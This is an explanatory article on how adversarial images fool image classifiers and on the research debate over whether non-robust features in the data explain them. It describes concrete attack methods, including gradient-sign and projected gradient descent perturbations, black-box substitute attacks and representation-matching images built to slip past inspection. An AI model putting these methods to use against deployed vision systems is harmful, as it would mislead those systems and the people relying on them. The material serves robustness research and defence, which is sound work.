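# How weaknesses in learned features are used to build adversarial images against classifiers

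## What is an adversarial image?

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered or composed so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives the wrong category while a person still sees the right one. In the best-known cases the alteration is too faint to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They very slightly changed the pixels of photographs that a neural network had classified correctly, and the network labeled the altered versions "ostrich". Across 64 such photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness.

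The weakness is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, how to find adversarial inputs by following gradients. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why such small changes work and a one-step method for finding them.

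### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel and are usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds an offset to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, go to the next layer.

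The list of numbers the network computes just before the class scores is its representation of the image. Each class has its own set of weights, and its score (or logit) is the sum of the representation weighted by them. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. If three classes score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Moving one point from the first class to the second swaps their shares, so the network predicts the second class instead.

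During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether a small change to each weight in a given direction would raise or lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find which small change to each pixel would raise the loss.

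Most experiments in this field use one of two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*) contains millions of images. Classifiers for it typically choose among 1,000 classes and take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Some early work also used MNIST, a set of small grey-scale handwritten digits.

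Two families of network come up repeatedly. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each filter detects the same pattern everywhere. The most common convolutional network is ResNet. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) made it trainable at depths of up to 152 layers by having each block of layers compute a correction to its input. A vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

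### How small is small?

The requirement that a person still sees the right class is hard to put into a formula, so most papers limit the size of the change instead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a version in which a perturbation δ is added to an image x. The network's top class for x + δ must differ from the correct one, and the size of δ must not exceed a radius ε, called the perturbation budget.

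The size of a perturbation can be measured in different ways. An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value, but not how many values change. The usual choices are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same length, 1.73. The first change would be hard to spot, while the second is a visible dot. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 allows both, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the first. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also consider ℓ0, the number of altered pixels, and acknowledge that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

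The budget stands in for human judgement only while it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attack in that test must have been weak. The budget also leaves out many adversarial images with visible changes. A sticker or an extra object in the scene can change the classifier's answer, and the image counts as adversarial as long as a person still names the main subject correctly.

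Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attack perturbs them within a stated budget. For example, Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value because nobody can try every perturbation within the budget, so a stronger attack may lower it.

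### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, such as "ostrich". An untargeted attack settles for any wrong class and is therefore easier.

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, but a universal attack uses one perturbation for many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one from 10,000 training images. They went through the images, and whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do it, then shrank the total back within a set limit. With each pixel value allowed to change by at most 10 out of 255, a single perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures count every changed label, including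 labels that were already wrong. When they mapped the new labels in one network, most of the images had moved to a few dominant classes out of 1,000.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send in images and see the predicted labels, sometimes with confidence scores. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is the right setting for a defender who wants to know the worst case, even though it may sound unrealistic.

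Hiding a classifier's weights gives limited protection. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that sends synthetic images to the target, records the labels, trains a substitute network on them, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute. The resulting images often fool the target too, an effect called transfer. Other methods query the target itself to estimate the gradient or search for the edge of a class. NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

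### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a classifier that computes a single weighted sum. For a CIFAR-10 image, such a classifier could add up the 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every pixel whose weight is positive and lowers every pixel whose weight is negative, each by the full 0.031. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, to the score, but all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so together they raise it by about 0.96.

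If the signs are random instead, the changes are just as large, but roughly half raise the score and half lower it, so the net change is typically √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation is some 55 times as effective, though to a person both would look like the same faint grain. In a two-class model that turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), lowering the score by 0.96 can take an image from 0.5, a 62% probability for the correct class, to −0.46, or 39%, while a change of 0.017 would barely affect the probability.

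In general, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes. A random change grows only with the square root of n. Larger images therefore favour the attacker: with 150,528 inputs the ratio between aligned and random rises from 55 to 388. (Real attacks lose a little of this, because a pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way.)

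Experiments also show that aligned changes cause far more errors than random ones. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations of average size 0.058 that caused an error on every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of digits. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise added, to see whether it would learn to ignore small changes. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, with an average confidence above 97%.

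Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost like weighted sums, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. The measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against the strict form of this claim. A network built from piecewise linear components is exactly linear only within certain regions of the input space, and an image and its adversarial version turned out to lie in different regions. The path between them also crossed more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. These results rule out a network that is linear over the whole perturbation budget, but they do less to undermine the arithmetic above, because a score can keep rising across several linear pieces if their slopes roughly agree.

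### Projected gradient descent

The best perturbation for a weighted sum follows the signs of the weights. For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes that gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by the full ε. With a large ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, it made one convolutional network misclassify 87% of images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels.

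One large step relies on the slope at the starting point holding all the way to the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack out of many small steps, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and ε the most that any pixel value may change. The attack usually starts at a random point within ε of the original image. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size, so every value moves by the same small amount α. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the projection Π sets it back to the limit. In practice, the attack also keeps each value within the valid range from black to white. It then repeats the calculation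 from the new image.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection Π is needed to keep the change within 8. In a targeted attack, each step descends the loss for the chosen wrong class. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker rescales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its signs, and Π shortens the whole perturbation when it exceeds the budget.

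This climb is not guaranteed to reach the worst perturbation, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out a rare, much higher peak that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

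### Training against the worst case

The same attack can go into training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's, the outer minimum. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss under the current weights, and the training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. If the inner loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget could succeed, but trained networks do not reach that point. *Adversarial robustness does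 not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained vision transformer with 79.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.3% robust accuracy at 4/255.

### What learning has to do with it

Some of the vulnerability exists before a network has learned anything. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step usually flips the two-class decision of a convolutional network with random, untrained weights. For typical inputs, the step's length is about ‖x‖/√d, up to a constant factor, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as a vector of d numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is about 1/55. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen too quickly. High dimension alone can therefore make a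 network vulnerable to small perturbations, much as in the weighted sum.

A trained network's errors, unlike a random network's, have structure: perturbations can reliably produce the label "ostrich", one pattern causes errors on thousands of photographs, and images made to fool one network also fool another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces much of this to non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Researchers dispute whether this explanation is right and which attacks it covers. The question is what in a learned representation makes adversarial images possible, and how someone can use that knowledge to build them.

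## What are non-robust features, and how were they shown to exist?

Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label but stop predicting it after a small perturbation, and a person may not recognise them. A classifier that separates cats from dogs can use the shape of the ears, but it can also use a faint regularity spread over thousands of pixels that no person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues turned this idea into definitions and tested it on photographs by building training sets in which only some of the patterns still predicted the label.

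### Useful, robust and non-robust

In a task with two classes, the label y can be written as +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image is. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that features are comparable.

A feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label:

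E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all images and their labels. If f is mostly positive for one class and mostly negative for the other, the product y · f(x) is mostly positive and so is its average. (A feature that consistently points the wrong way is no loss, because −f is then useful.)

A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

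E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its robust usefulness (its usefulness under attack) equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. Under an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is ε times the length of the weight vector, divided by the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. A weighted sum that hardly varies between images is therefore easy to reverse, because a small change to the image moves it beyond its natural range. Goh computed both kinds of usefulness for a set of basic patterns that together make up the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10. The fine-grained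 patterns were less robust and also less useful. No single pattern was both clearly useful and non-robust, but adding many of the non-robust patterns together produced a feature that was.

### Why ordinary training does not distinguish them

In this framework a classifier predicts the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x), where b is an offset and w_f is the weight of feature f. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

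−E[ y · ( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ) ]

If both classes are equally common, the offset averages out and the loss becomes −Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ], where E[ y · f(x) ] is the usefulness of feature f. For a weight vector of fixed length, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to its feature's usefulness, regardless of how the feature behaves under perturbation. The losses used in practice have a different form, but they also depend only on the unperturbed training images.

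Under adversarial training, by contrast, a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss instead of lowering it.

### Many weak features against one strong one

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task simple enough to work out by hand. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Every other feature is weak, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly from zero towards the label.

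Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction. Each one predicts the label correctly 50.8% of the time. Their average also has a mean of 0.02, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when noise shifts it more than two standard deviations against the label, so it is right about 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature.

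Now let an attacker move every feature by up to 0.04. Each weak feature shifts by 4% of its own standard deviation, which would be hard to detect in any one of them. The average moves from 0.02 on the correct side to 0.02 on the wrong side, its standard deviation stays at 0.01, and its accuracy drops to about 2.3%. The strong feature, with values of +1 and −1, hardly changes. (Tsipras and colleagues assume a slightly larger mean, which for 10,000 features would be at least 0.03. The average is then right more than 99% of the time, and less than 1% under attack.)

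By these definitions, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.89 after rescaling to variance 1, and the strong feature has 0.90, so the simple loss above gives them almost equal weight. Under attack, the usefulness of the weak average falls to −0.89 and that of the strong feature to 0.86, so adversarial training would give the weak features no weight.

A classifier that combines all the features optimally reaches 99.2% clean accuracy, but its accuracy falls below 10% under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task, any classifier with clean error rate e has robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

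The factor of 19 comes from images in which the strong feature and the weak features indicate different classes. In ordinary data, this happens in 5% of images, and the weak features indicate the correct class, so an accurate classifier has to follow them. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class. They then conflict with the strong feature in 95% of images, 19 times as many, and indicate the wrong class in all of them. More training data would not help, since even the classifier with the lowest possible error follows the weak features.

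Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real data by training a linear classifier to separate handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

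### A training set filtered through a robust network

With digits and a linear classifier, a researcher can choose which pixels to keep, but the features of a photograph are complicated functions of all its pixels, and nobody has a list of them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used a trained network to filter the features. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Such a network should rely mostly on robust features, and its representation g(x) should contain the features it uses.

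They then replaced each training image x with a new one. Starting from another training image chosen at random, they changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's representation of it was close to the representation of x:

min over x′ of ‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖₂

After 1,000 steps, they stored x′ with the label of x. The starting image is unrelated to that label, so whatever remains of it in x′ doesn't help predict the label. Only the features that the robust network computes should still predict it. These images form the robust training set.

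For comparison, they made the non-robust training set by repeating the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. They then trained networks from scratch on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. The table's perturbation budgets, ℓ2 lengths of 0.25 and 0.5, would change each pixel value by about 1 and 2 of the 255 brightness steps if spread evenly.

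| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust set saw no adversarial images in training, yet it classified 48.2% of test images correctly under the smaller attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained in the ordinary way on the original photographs. Since only the data had changed, part of the vulnerability must come from the data. Ilyas and colleagues also tested two other explanations. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, which is evidence against the new images encoding the weights of the filtering network. Using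 up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second kind of attack lowered the accuracy by no more than two points, which is evidence against the original attack being too weak.

Training on the robust set is still a poor substitute for adversarial training. Part of the gap arises because the filtered images differ from ordinary ones. On test images passed through the same filter, robust accuracy at 0.25 was 62.5%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and found a larger gap. At 3/255 their robust-set network kept 42.2% accuracy, against 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They then used the robust-set network as a filter, and the resulting images looked much like those from an ordinary network. They concluded that non-robust features remain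 in the robust set and that ordinary training picks them up again.

### The same optimisation as an attack

Images in the non-robust set look like the random images from which the optimisation started, not like the images whose labels they carry. For example, an image that began as a ship and was optimised to match the representation of a dog still looks like a ship, but the filtering network classifies it as a dog. Matching representations in an ordinary network therefore produces adversarial images.

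This works because the class scores depend on the image only through its representation, so two images with the same representation get the same scores. The lead of class a over class b differs between x and x′ by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, where w_a and w_b are the weights of the two classes. The attacker needs a target image and white-box access, but no target label. To limit the change, the attacker keeps x′ within ε of the starting image, using projected gradient descent as before.

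Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already used this as an attack. They randomly paired ImageNet photographs, one as the source and the other as the guide, and changed each of the source's pixel values by at most 10 out of 255 to bring its representation closer to the guide's. One early convolutional network assigned the guide's class to 95 of 100 altered images and the source's class to none. Several other networks assigned the guide's class to between 97% and 100% of the altered images. The altered images showed no visible trace of the guide.

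The altered images shared more with the guide than a predicted label. For each one, Sabour and colleagues found the three training images of the predicted class with the closest representations. In 71% to 91% of cases, depending on the network, these were the same three as for the guide. An ordinary targeted attack only has to push an image across the border into the target class. These altered images had representations among those of the guide's natural neighbours, so a defender who examined them for anything unusual would find little.

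The same procedure is less effective on a robust network. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) matched representations in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while limiting the distance from the source image. In the ordinary network, they could always get close to the target representation with a small change to the image. In the adversarially trained network, they could do so only with changes much larger than those used in its training, and the images then began to look like the target. Even under a tight limit, some recognisable parts of the target appeared in the robust network's images. The same optimisation can thus produce very different training sets from the two networks, because a robust network's representation is hard to change without changing what a person sees.

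### Learning from wrong labels

The non-robust set suggests that a network can learn from patterns that people cannot see. A second pair of datasets tests this more directly, using ordinary targeted attacks instead of representation matching. The procedure for CIFAR-10 has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a target class. In the random-target version every class is equally likely. In the fixed-target version the target is always the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer" and every deer a "dog".
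3. Run a targeted attack on the classifier, with 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make it predict the target class.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

To a person, the result looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. In the random-target set, about one image in ten keeps its own label by chance, so the visible content gives no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on the original, unperturbed test images with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

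| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with only wrong labels, such as cats labelled "deer" and deer labelled "dog", classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations in the training images could have taught it the right associations, so the perturbation towards "deer" must contain something that real photographs of deer also contain. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that dataset.

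Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if the perturbations had exploited only accidental quirks of the attacked network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which carry no information about real photographs, and failed on the test set. This shows that some adversarial perturbations consist of useful features, though the researchers do not claim that all do. Others have built adversarial images from which a new network learns almost nothing.

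Later checks supported the result. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the networks scored 55% after training on random targets and 44% after training on fixed targets. In a replication, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% on the original test set.

### Why the lower figure is the stronger evidence

The random-target network does better on the test set, but some of its accuracy may come from robust features rather than non-robust ones. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can move it slightly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned label every time, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn from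 this small correlation that positive values mean "cat", which is also true of ordinary images.

With fixed targets this cannot happen, because every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat". The attack lowers the robust feature from 1 to 0.9 for cats, so the feature still strongly indicates the original class, and its correlation with the assigned label is −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would learn the swapped labels and misclassify the test images. Any accuracy the network reaches on the original labels is therefore in spite of the robust features.

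Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the difference with a linear classifier restricted to ten demonstrably robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target set, so at least some of the random-target result comes from robust features. It scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target set.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues tested what a network learns when the perturbations carry little information. They built a fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, which small perturbations seldom fool. A network trained on this set gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label ("deer" for a cat) to 65.5%, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong names. A network trained on the set built from an ordinary classifier gave the correct label to 43.7%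 and the shifted label to 16.2%. In that set, both the visible content and the perturbations predicted the training label, and the network relied more on the perturbations.

The fixed-target result also addresses a gap in the definitions. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful because it predicts the label, and as non-robust because an attacker can reverse it through its fragile part, but only its robust part is predictive. If all non-robust features were like this, the perturbations would flip only the useless part, and the useful part would stay paired with the wrong label. A network trained on fixed targets would then fail on the test set. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, so the fragile patterns are themselves predictive. Neither Goh nor Ilyas and colleagues had a formal definition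 that separates such mixtures from features whose fragile patterns are predictive.

The experiments show that non-robust features exist in standard datasets, that a network can learn a reasonably accurate classifier from them alone, and that it will do so even when a person would find the labels easier to predict from visible features. They do not measure how much an ordinary network depends on non-robust features when it trains on correctly labelled images.

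### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a task simple enough for proofs. The images of each class follow a normal distribution, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other. Both distributions have the same shape, which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others.

The best classifier for such data measures distance relative to the clouds' spread in each direction. A move of 0.2 is negligible in a direction where images of one class normally differ by 1, and large in a direction where they differ by 0.1. Under the attacker's ℓ2 limit, a move of 0.2 counts the same in every direction. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a move that is small in ℓ2 distance is large relative to the spread, so it changes the classifier's output a great deal.

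An example with two directions shows how a feature can be useful but non-robust. Within each class, the first direction has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The class centres are at +2 and −2 in the first direction, and at +0.2 and −0.2 in the second. Each direction alone separates the classes with 97.7% accuracy, and the best classifier uses both and reaches 99.8%. A push of 0.40 is enough to take an image from one class centre to this classifier's border, even though the two centres are about 4 apart. Nearly all of the push goes into the second direction, which moves from 0.2 to about −0.2, the other class's centre, while the first direction barely changes.

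For the general case, Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker a price C for the size of the perturbation instead of a fixed budget. They proved that the attack then raises the classifier's loss by

Σᵢ ( C·σᵢ / (C·σᵢ − 1) )² − d

Here d is the number of directions and σᵢ is the variance of the data in direction i. The penalty C must be greater than 1/σᵢ for every direction. If a direction's variance is only just above 1/C, its term is very large. With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the increase is 6. If the variances are instead 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, the increase is about 36. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, because the distance measure based on the data then agrees with the attacker's.

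In this model, adversarial training leaves the class centres unchanged but alters the estimated shape of the clouds. It blends the true shape with a round one, more heavily as the budget grows, so the classifier treats the narrow directions as wider than they are and gives them less weight. In the two-direction example, a blend that raises the estimated variances from 1 and 0.01 to 1.10 and 0.08 increases the push needed to change the classification at the class centre from 0.40 to 1.3. Clean accuracy falls from 99.8% to 98.8% because the classifier makes less use of a direction that predicts the label.

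Non-robust features do not always make such a loss of accuracy inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a closely related task in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training produces a different classifier that is accurate but easy to fool, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

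## Do all adversarial images exploit features of the data?

The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that some perturbations consist of patterns that also predict the label in real photographs, but it left open whether all of them do. In 2019 the online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the paper and published six comments with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but rebuilt the experiment independently and found that it worked. Researchers still disagreed about how widely the result applied.

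In the replies, Engstrom and colleagues describe two ways an adversarial image might work. It may exploit a defect in one trained network, which relies on a pattern that doesn't predict the labels of new photographs. Better training should then remove the weakness. Or the image may reverse a pattern that does predict the label, in which case even a network without defects is vulnerable.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

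Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial images that contain no features. Ordinary PGD is poorly suited to this because it can add real features of the target class even when the attack doesn't need them. For example, perturbing a picture of a dog towards "plane" probably makes it a little bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

To keep such features out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as the target network f but different random starting weights. The attack then lowers a loss with two parts:

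L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

t is the target class, y is the correct class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the extra networks. Lowering the first term pushes f towards t, while lowering the second keeps the other ten networks predicting y. A pattern that all the networks treat as evidence for t would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search steers away from it.

Nakkiran tested the images on a freshly trained network, then repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2.

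| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on the images: correct label | After training on the images: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Two-part loss, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Two-part loss, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack is nearly as successful as PGD on the network it targets but almost never works on others. A network trained on its images learns to associate their visible content with the wrong labels, and it classifies only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. These perturbations exploit something specific to the network they target.

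Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in a footnote to their paper, but argued that useful non-robust features are enough for their main point, since repairing every bug would still leave those features open to attack. That seems right. They also argued that PGD perturbations must contain more than a trace of real features, because their own fixed-target network followed the perturbations more often than the visible content, by 43.7% to 16.2%. Nakkiran's replication supports this argument less. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the network followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%, and under the ℓ2 attack the two rates were close. Whether a network learns the perturbations or the visible content evidently depends on the details of the attack.

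Nakkiran also showed that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image in the artificial task was entirely black or white, on a scale from −1 to 1, with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network's output had to change very steeply to fit the wrong labels. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example as a demonstration of overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training set.

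Nakkiran's remaining objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. A feature's usefulness is an average over natural images. For any robust feature, there is a function that agrees with it on every natural image but has the opposite sign on images very close to them. That function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, whatever the data look like. So the definition can't be used to determine whether a given weakness comes from the data, and the argument has to rest on experiments.

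### Leaks from the attacked network

Two other comments questioned whether the fixed-target and random-target experiments show what they seem to show, since both datasets were made using an already trained network.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel all 50,000 training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images it had mislabelled reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91% of real digits.

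Wallace argues that the wrong labels in the adversarial datasets carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them partly copies that network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network must be copying features, because the experiment works across different architectures. For example, a half-trained network might have learned that green backgrounds mean "frog" and so call a horse on grass a frog. A new network that learns "green means frog" from the horse has learned something true about frogs. They also point to Nakkiran's images, which also carry labels from a trained network but teach a new network nothing useful. This is a strong reply, because if copying alone explained the result, both datasets should work.

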